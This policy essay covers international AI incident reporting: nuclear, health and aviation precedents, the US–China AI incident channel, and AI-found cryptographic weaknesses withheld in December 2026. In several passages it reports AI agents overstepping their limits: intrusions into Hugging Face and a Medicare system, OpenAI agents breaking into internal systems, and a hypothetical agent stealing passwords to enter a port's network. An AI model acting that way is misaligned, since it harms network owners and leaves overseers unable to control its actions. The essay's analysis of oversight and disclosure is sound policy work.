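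AI accidents differ most from nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and plane crashes in how hard they are to detect. Radiation drifts over a border and sets off an alarm, sick people turn up in hospitals, and a crashed plane leaves wreckage. The Medicare agent left no sign that anyone in Australia noticed. Even a victim that notices a break-in, as Hugging Face did, may not know whose agent it was. The Early Notification Convention could do without inspectors because Sweden had radiation detectors. An AI treaty that copied its text would have the same weak wording, with no detectors to back it up.

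As partial substitutes, governments could require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs, and could give an international body a power like the WHO's to follow up reports from employees, researchers and victims. Article 8 of the nuclear convention has the IAEA help certain countries without nuclear plants to plan radiation monitoring if they border a nuclear country that has not joined the convention. Countries without AI developers could get similar help to recognise intrusions by AI agents into their networks.

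An air crash happens in one place, so one country takes charge of the investigation, but copies of a faulty AI model may fail in thirty countries on the same day, on servers in five more. Aviation rules partly address this problem. When a crash happens outside any country's territory, the country where the aircraft is registered investigates. For AI, the developer's home country could take that role, with the other countries entitled to send representatives. Aviation regulators have also dealt with faults that many machines share. After two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the whole fleet within days of the second crash, because they knew who owned every plane. A developer can similarly shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, nobody has a list of the copies.

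AI companies also control the evidence more than any airline does. Regulations require airliners to carry flight recorders, and Annex 13 gives the chief investigator "unhampered access" to them after an accident. AI developers decide what most of their agents' logs contain and how long to keep them. OpenAI also set the terms of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Under rules like aviation's, a public investigator would have decided what to examine, and OpenAI's engineers would have taken part as advisers.

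The last problem is setting the threshold for a serious AI accident. Aviation rules can define an accident in a page because everyone agrees that a dead passenger or a broken wing counts. Nobody has agreed how many wrong medical answers, or how deep an intrusion, would make an AI accident serious. The nuclear convention shows that governments can sign a treaty with a vague threshold, and the ruthenium case shows how a government can then use that vagueness to avoid reporting. The WHO's four questions seem a better starting point, because officials can answer them early and they also apply to kinds of harm that nobody has listed.

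### Proposals to copy these systems for AI

The nuclear model has attracted the most famous supporters. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023), then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. An international authority would inspect and require audits of systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, and restrict how companies used them. They argued that such AI could threaten humanity's existence, so reacting to accidents would not be enough. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, said a few weeks later that he was favourable to the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency.

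Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year that the IAEA may not be the best model. There are good reasons to agree. IAEA inspectors mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They can weigh and seal uranium, but a model's weights are harder to track because anyone with access can copy them to a disk. The IAEA also has much less power over accidents than the proposal implies, since most of its safety standards are voluntary. Supporters can reply that training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. That would help inspectors find out who is building a powerful model, but they would still learn little about what an agent did in a particular accident.

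Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, prefer the aviation model. They propose an international AI organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, much as ICAO audits whether governments supervise their airlines properly. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. National regulators would inspect companies, so governments would not have to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable laboratories. The threat of losing trade would give governments a reason to comply.

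The trade penalty is also the weak point. It would work against a small country, but few governments would stop buying AI products from the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. An audit would show only whether a country had a competent regulator. China has a competent aviation regulator but still has not explained the crash of 2022. If the organisation added a duty to report accidents, it would have to keep those reports separate from its certification decisions, or governments would expect to be penalised for reporting, as South Africa was.

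In 2016, the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman more modestly proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures independently. A single country could set one up without waiting for a treaty. But the NTSB could study the China Eastern data only because Annex 13 gave it a place in another country's investigation. An American AI board would have no such right abroad, just as an Australian board would have had no right to OpenAI's logs.

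In its interim report of December 2023, a UN advisory body on AI listed incident reporting and emergency response among the functions that international institutions should eventually perform. In its final report of September 2024, it did not recommend a new agency, though it accepted that governments might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. The bodies that the UN has created since then have no such powers.

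A treaty limited to notification would be much easier to agree on than any agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* needed only three countries to enter into force, and it did so in October 1986, six months after Chernobyl. Countries could also apply it provisionally before ratifying it. Both the Soviet Union and the United States joined. Just Security's idea of notification agreements between governments comes closest to this approach.

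There are two practical objections to a narrow treaty. A government can pass on only what its companies tell it, so the treaty would achieve little unless the countries with the leading developers first passed reporting laws with a lower threshold than California's. An alert about an unrepaired weakness could also help an attacker if it went to every member at once. Following the nuclear convention's procedure would reduce that risk. Governments would first send the basic facts to the affected countries and provide details later, in confidence if necessary.

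The United States would be the hardest country to persuade to join. Its government refused the amended health regulations, so it may not welcome a duty to report its own companies' failures to other countries. It might more readily accept an arrangement with one other country, such as the channel for AI incidents it has announced with China, but Australia would benefit only if one of the two chose to pass the warning on.

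## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government suspects the other of breaking into its computer networks, so either could easily mistake a stray AI agent from the other country for an attack.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing specific risks. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed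 when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how Washington had staffed the talks.

The US and Chinese governments went more than two years without another official AI dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

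The United States proposed the incident channel on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI. China accepted the proposal within a week. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Bessent kept the dispute over American chip exports out of the proposal, which probably made it easier to accept.

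Both governments announced the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, in slightly different words. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House called the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised a channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers throughout to "AI", including an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference could matter if a duty officer has to decide whether a faulty hospital program counts as super intelligence, though it shouldn't matter much if everyone remembers that the two terms mean the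 same thing.

Neither version limits the channel to national security, as Bessent's proposal had, and neither defines an incident. The Chinese list includes a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments haven't said whether they would use the AI channel or the military one if the AI in a military drone malfunctioned.

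They also emphasised different dangers. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", which suggests deliberate harm, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent was more concerned with accidents that one side might misread. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

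Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article mentions neither guardrails nor the incident channel, and the "action plan" it announces is for the relationship as a whole. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

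The Shenzhen meeting therefore seems to have settled nothing about how the channel will operate. The published accounts also leave it unclear whether the channel has opened or whether officials held the AI exchange due in November.

### What an alert channel has to specify

The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist and that it should be bilateral. They need to answer seven more questions for the channel to work.

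| Question | Status | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: which events count? | One side only | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents; the September statements have only "incidents" |
| Sender: who must raise the alarm? | One side only | Bessent wants each side to be able to warn about its own models; no office named |
| Recipient: who answers? | Country agreed, office unknown | The other government |
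| Response time: how soon must the recipient reply? | Unknown | Bessent wants "prompt" warnings, but that concerns sending them |
| Minimum content: what must an alert contain? | Unknown | Nothing |
| Confirmation: how can the recipient check it? | Unknown | Nothing |
| Next step: what happens after an alert? | Unknown | Nothing |

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement on who would staff the channel. This is the most urgent gap, because a message about an agent still moving through a network could not be left in a shared inbox, which is where OpenAI's warning to Australia waited. Permanent officials should run the channel so that it does not lapse when a new president takes office, as the Geneva talks did.

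*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes that the channel cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by people outside government and unintended cross-border effects. It would leave clearly hostile acts by either state to other channels. This division is sensible in principle, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an act was hostile. A reporting threshold based on visible effects would be easier to apply. For example, each government could report whenever an AI system from its country has entered or disrupted an important network in the other, whatever the apparent reason.

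### An agent stops a port

Suppose that, in a week when the American and Chinese navies are both exercising near Taiwan, an American company asks an AI agent to study shipping delays. At 2 am Chinese time, the agent breaks into the scheduling system of a Chinese container port to get better data, and its requests overload the system and stop the cranes. The port's engineers find stolen passwords and traffic from rented servers in Virginia. A military planner in Beijing could see this as the start of an American attack on China's supply lines.

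At 5 am the company notices, stops the agent and calls the American government. An hour later Washington sends a message through the channel:

- An AI agent belonging to an American company entered the port's network at 2 am.
- No government agency ordered it to.
- The company stopped it at 5 am.
- It used four accounts and six server addresses, listed below.
- An engineer who can answer questions is waiting at this number.

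The message gives Chinese officials an innocent explanation and lets them block the accounts and check whether the activity really ended at five. Even if they remain suspicious, they have a reason to wait before retaliating. Researchers at Tsinghua University's CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warn that where mistrust is this deep, governments could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation.

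But a real attacker could send the same message to delay a response. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much the message should count:

odds of an accident after the message = odds before it × (chance of this message after an accident ÷ chance of this message after an attack)

Suppose Washington would send such a message after 80% of accidents and 20% of attacks. The message would then multiply the odds of an accident by four. Officials who had thought an accident and an attack equally likely would raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to 80%. But if they had started at 10%, as they might during a week of naval exercises, the message would raise their estimate only to about 31%.

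To persuade them, Washington would have to add something an attacker would not want to give away, such as a complete list of the accounts and programs the agent had used, because handing it over means losing access to the port. If Washington were five times as likely to provide such a list after an accident as after an attack, the probability that the incident was an accident would rise from 31% to 69%. Chinese engineers could test the list by searching the network. If they found a hidden program missing from it, their suspicion would return, so Washington should state clearly what it has not yet established.

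By the same arithmetic, having a channel also creates a risk. If Chinese officials start from even odds and expect a message after 80% of accidents, they would take silence as evidence of an attack and put the chance of an accident at only 20%. Yet the American government may be silent because the company has not noticed the accident, as happened at first with the Medicare breach. The channel should therefore let the country that was hit ask first, and both sides should accept "we don't know yet, and we are checking" as a proper answer. Bessent has described warnings that each country would send about its own models, which does not clearly include questions from the country that was hit.

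### What the message can leave out

None of the five items in the port message reveals how the company built its model. To get the cranes moving, Chinese engineers need to know what the agent did inside their network, and much of that is in their own logs. They do not need the model's weights, training methods or confidential instructions. American and Chinese limits on exporting data could delay a later exchange of full logs, but they should not delay a message this short.

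Details of the weakness the agent used to get in are harder to share. Washington can describe a wrongly configured password page at one port, but describing a flaw in software that ports use worldwide could help Chinese hackers break into American ports. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, and American officials suspect that its intelligence services use the reports. The American government also has a formal procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret for its own use, so Chinese officials would have similar worries about telling Washington.

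A first message can avoid this by giving steps to stop the damage without describing the flaw, such as disconnecting the port's scheduling system and resetting four accounts. The company would meanwhile tell the software's maker about the flaw, and the port would get the full explanation with the repair. Until then, the port would depend partly on American advice, which its managers might dislike.

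The company could make later evidence more trustworthy by immediately sending a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code calculated from a file. In practice, any change to the file would produce a different code. If the company later released the logs, Chinese investigators could check that nobody had altered them since it sent the fingerprint, but could not tell whether someone had altered them earlier.

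### Calls that Moscow answered and Beijing did not

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real direct line between Washington and Moscow carried typed text. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and the governments opened the line the following August. Text gave each side time to translate and think, and operators sent test messages day and night to make sure the line worked.

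The Washington–Moscow hotline helped the United States explain an ambiguous event in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The Soviet navy was in the area and could see what they did, but an AI agent's behaviour is much harder for outsiders to watch.

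In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. From 1988 they ran permanently staffed centres that exchanged routine notices about missiles, which gave the staff regular practice. The United States and Russia extended this link to cyber incidents in 2013. Three years later the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The link delivered the warning but did not settle who was responsible, and Russia continued to deny interfering.

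Washington's record of crisis communication with Beijing is worse. The two countries' leaders have had a direct telephone line since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and Washington said its planners had picked the wrong building. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week, and the Chinese government rejected the explanation. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing with authority to talk.

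In February 2023, China said that a balloon over the United States was a civilian craft that the wind had blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down. China's defence minister then declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two ministries had shared a direct line since 2008. The Pentagon later said it believed the balloon had gathered no intelligence while crossing the country.

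All this suggests that better equipment would not have helped much. Chinese officials were reluctant to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and answering could look like accepting the American account. The AI channel could partly avoid this problem if both governments agreed beforehand that an acknowledgement means only "we have received your message". A duty officer could then send one within minutes without seeking approval. Regular tests would show whether each side does so.

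### Is the channel worth having?

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 is a more encouraging precedent for supporters. Under it, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. They want a similar standing dialogue on AI before a crisis makes it necessary. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024, so the format can evidently survive a dispute, though it may be unavailable while the dispute lasts.

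The second argument in favour is that the two countries share many weaknesses. Their companies often use the same software, and American businesses run Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If a fault makes one of these models ignore its instructions, users in both countries need to know. The Center for American Progress (2026), an American think tank close to the Democrats, thinks recent incidents with rogue agents make it urgent for governments to talk about losing control of AI, even if they distrust each other.

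Sceptics can point out that some intrusions are deliberate. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, cites an American general's warning about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington links to the Chinese state. He said the group was seeking ways to disrupt foreign military intervention in a conflict involving China. If Beijing reported that a Chinese company's AI agent had accidentally entered an American power grid, many officials in Washington would assume the accident was a cover story. The channel could even make such cover stories more tempting.

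Alerts can also reveal intelligence to the other government. From the port message, China would learn that an American company has an agent able to break into a port, and that the company took three hours to notice. China's reply might reveal how well it monitors its own networks. This risk is real but small in a voluntary channel, because each government chooses what to send and the victim has usually already seen the worst of the incident. The channel's weakness is that either government can also choose to send nothing.

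The unanswered calls are the strongest reason to doubt the channel, because Beijing has been least willing to talk in the weeks when a channel would be most valuable. Even so, setting it up would cost very little, and an unanswered message would leave both countries roughly where they are now. The channel would be dangerous mainly if officials came to rely on it and read too much into silence. The two sides could reduce that danger by using it routinely, beginning with monthly tests and reports of minor accidents. This would also give them a record of honest messages to draw on when a serious accident happened.

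### Countries outside the channel

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives two reasons for keeping the channel bilateral: the two countries lead in the most capable AI, and a small group has fewer competing agendas to reconcile. Both reasons are fair, but they leave a gap when an incident affects other countries. If the shipping agent had also entered ports in Brazil and Vietnam, China would have its explanation by six in the morning, but the published terms don't require either government to tell Brazil or Vietnam. A government that received details in confidence might also feel unable to pass them on.

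The two powers also disagree about where their talks should lead. In October, Wang said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump took a similar position in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This disagreement should not prevent either government from forwarding a warning to a port in Brazil, since that involves no global rules. The two governments could agree in advance that either may pass on the time, the system involved, the signs of trouble and a contact. The nuclear notification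 convention already requires warnings of this kind.

George Chen, a consultant quoted by ABC News, thinks the channel "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Nuclear history offers some support for this. After its 1971 agreement with the United States, the Soviet Union signed similar ones with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977. But those agreements came five and six years later, and most countries never signed one.

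An incident may also involve a third country that suffers no damage. If the American company had rented its servers in Malaysia, the port's engineers would have traced the intrusion there, and Chinese officials might have demanded an explanation from a government that had never heard of the agent. The first message should also go to the country hosting the servers, so that its officials can preserve the records and cut off anything still running.

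## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI and withheld, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is a hazard found by AI, not an accident, since no model broke into anything and there is no public sign that anyone has been harmed. But the case shows the choice between openness and safety more clearly than any accident does. A warning about an AI agent that has broken into a port's systems can leave out the flaw it used, but here people need to be warned about the flaw itself. Anyone who learned how to exploit it might be able to read private messages or impersonate a bank.

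### What the companies found

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could break the two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world follows, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

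In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They name no algorithms and withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first, "promptly" by their own account, and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

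Both companies are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Moving early is expensive, so it is better evidence than their wording of how seriously they take the findings.

The only evidence for the dates is weak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), which labels its own story a rumour, summarises a New York Times report based on unnamed sources. It says that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. If these dates are right, the public did not learn of the flaw until one to two months after Anthropic found it.

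### Who knew, and who had to guess

The US government gave the first public warning on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects America's most sensitive networks. In a statement with two other agencies, it said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In an advisory the same day, the NSA told the operators of those sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

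These two messages are compatible. The advisory says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If an organisation needs five years to replace its cryptography, and its files must stay secret for ten years, the old cryptography has to hold for fifteen. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the operators already faced a deadline on 1 January, so part of the urgency also predates the AI findings.

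Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

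Britain appears to be the only foreign government that has publicly confirmed a briefing. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, has also confirmed one. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) lists eight companies that endorsed the government's push: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. An endorsement does not show that a company has seen the evidence.

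It is unclear how much NIST knows. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST's only statement expresses confidence in the post-quantum standards and promises an earlier retirement date for the old ones. The statement names no algorithms and does not seem to address the private findings. The promise suggests, but does not confirm, that NIST has been told something.

*Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az, relays a Politico report that EU countries feared Washington was not giving them full information. Officials had to reassure the public without enough reliable facts. Three days later, *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reported that European officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies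 to judge the security of their own infrastructure. There is no public sign that Washington used its new AI incident channel to tell Beijing about the weaknesses.

Experts without official information tried to work out what had been discovered. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of those curves, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers can use that word for an algorithm that is merely weaker than promised. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

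Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and bring down important systems. A vague warning can therefore do harm. However, post-quantum standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves, so organisations know what to install even if they do not know which of the two is weaker. The missing information mainly affects what they should replace first.

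### Why coordinated disclosure is harder for mathematics

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw warns the product's maker privately and normally gives it a fixed time, often 90 days, to repair the flaw. The finder then publishes the details so that others can check the repair and avoid the same mistake. Without a deadline, the maker could ignore the report indefinitely.

This can work even for a flaw that affects many companies. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He and the main software makers worked on it in secret for months and released their fixes together in July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate publicly for a month, but one of them guessed the flaw within two weeks.

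A flaw in widely used mathematics is harder to handle. There is no single maker to tell, and even perfectly written software is vulnerable if it uses the weak algorithm. The only full repair may be to replace the algorithm at both ends of every connection. Phones and browsers can update automatically, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. But bank cards, passports, cars and satellites can stay in use for many years, and some need new hardware. The finders would therefore have to keep the flaw secret for years instead of 90 days.

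Repair instructions also give clues to the flaw. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Operators need that list, but Valsorda used it to make his guess. No repair can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

Cryptographers have usually published the mathematical weaknesses they find. In 2005 a Chinese team showed that SHA-1, a common method for making digital fingerprints of files, was weaker than its designers had intended. Nobody produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint until 2017, so publication gave users twelve years' warning. This is a good argument for openness, but AI may weaken it, because a model that can find a mathematical weakness may also be able to turn it into a practical attack much sooner.

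### HAWK: publication with nobody exposed

In July 2026 Anthropic had published an attack on a different algorithm, HAWK, which was a candidate for a post-quantum standard for digital signatures. These signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

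The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Publication exposed no users, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Had the weakness stayed secret, NIST might have approved the scheme and companies might have spent years installing it. The same post described a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That was also safe to publish, because the attack works only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, and the real versions have at least ten. Anthropic therefore seems to decide what to publish based on whether an attack threatens systems in use, which is a sensible test.

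Publication also let outsiders check the result. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up is harder to check, even with a computer-verified proof, because experts still have to confirm that the proof addresses the right question.

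The public has to trust the two companies and the government agencies about the December findings. The companies could reduce the need for that trust without revealing their methods. If the attack is practical, independent cryptographers could create new keys and ask the companies to break them, but this test would not work if the attack is only a speed-up. In either case, publishing a digital fingerprint of their unpublished papers now would let outsiders confirm later that the papers already existed.

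### Leaks and the people left unprotected

Suppose that each recipient of a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, and that the recipients act independently. The chance that all of n recipients keep the secret is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98^n

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the weakness, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 11% with 6 recipients and about 98% with 190, roughly the number of countries in the world. It passes 50% at 35 recipients. To keep the risk at 11% with 190 recipients, each would have to be about thirty times less likely to leak it. The 2% is illustrative, because nobody knows the real figure.

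The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Time.** If the 2% applies to each year, the risk with 6 recipients rises from 11% to about 45% over five years, and replacing cryptography can take at least that long.
- **Differences between recipients.** Some guard secrets much better than others, and one spy or one faulty program could expose several at once.
- **Rediscovery.** Somebody else may find the weakness without any leak. If OpenAI did so within weeks and without hints, other developers could probably do it too. If it knew what Anthropic had found, its success shows less.
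- **Use.** An intelligence agency can exploit the method without ever leaking it.
- **Benefit.** The formula counts the danger of telling people but not the protection they gain.

Limiting knowledge of a flaw to a few people does not always keep it safe either. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use, but its tools leaked. In May 2017 attackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Anthropic and OpenAI must now protect their findings from intruders, and in July OpenAI's own agents broke into the company's internal systems.

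People can also suffer when no one tells their government about a weakness. In February 2017, researchers told Infineon, a German chipmaker, that its chips were producing weak cryptographic keys. Estonia had used the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, which its citizens use to sign contracts and vote online. The Estonian government could not warn them or plan a replacement until the end of August, when the researchers told it about the problem.

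In December 2026 every government could read the NSA's advice. But a country that does not know which algorithm is weak, or how much an attack costs, cannot judge whether to replace its identity cards or its tax system first. That is a particular problem for poorer countries, which can afford to replace only a few systems at a time.

Whitehouse's reassurance about criminals also makes the secrecy harder for other governments to accept. If only well-equipped states can exploit the weakness, their most likely targets include other states. The German foreign ministry, for example, has more reason to worry than people in Berlin do about their bank accounts.

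### Three tiers of information

The alternative to telling everyone or almost no one is tiered sharing, in which each group gets only what it needs.

| Tier | What it would contain here | Who would get it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | What to replace, how soon, and whom to ask | Everyone | Published, but without saying which algorithms the findings affect |
| Technical evidence | The affected algorithms and key sizes, and the rough cost of an attack | Those who can repair: standards bodies, national cyber agencies, makers of software and chips | US agencies, Britain and Cloudflare have received briefings; how many others have is unknown |
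| Hazardous detail | The working method | The finders and a few cryptographers who check it | The companies have restricted access, but have not said who has it |

The middle tier is the hardest to design. Soghoian points out that encryption depends partly on volunteers and underfunded laboratories, so the people who can repair it number at least in the hundreds and live in many countries. By the leak calculation, a group that large would probably not keep a secret for long, so the middle tier should contain only information whose leak would be tolerable. Leaking the name of an algorithm would probably be tolerable, since attackers have studied all the common ones for decades. The name would still help a rival with a powerful model decide where to look, but the published guidance and press reports have already narrowed the search.

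For that reason, the case for withholding the method is much stronger than the case for withholding the name. No hospital or ministry needs the method to replace its cryptography. The US government and the companies may also have a good reason for keeping the name secret, but they have not given one.

### Who should choose the tiers?

So far the two companies and the US government have made the decisions, and the government may be taking more control. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research. According to Soghoian, Reuters also reported that the NSA had already stopped the companies' work on cryptography, and had proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. VandeHei (2026), in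 *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's dealings with the companies to "a secret regulatory regime". But Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency has disputed claims that it asked for a pause, so it is unclear how much research has stopped.

A pause would mean fewer dangerous secrets to protect while organisations replace their systems. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound as long as defenders are told of the findings. It is much weaker if only the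 companies and an intelligence agency know about them.

The NSA has the expertise to judge an attack, but it has a conflict of interest. A "first look" would show a new method to professional codebreakers before most of the people who could protect against it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, a question that nobody without access to classified information can answer. Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreign cryptographers, including Europeans who helped design the post-quantum standards that the NSA wants organisations to adopt.

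The companies shouldn't choose alone either, since they can protect their own systems with knowledge that their competitors and customers lack. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government, and cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk openly. This would be an improvement because NIST has no codebreaking mission, but NIST is an American agency, so the change would not settle Europe's complaint.

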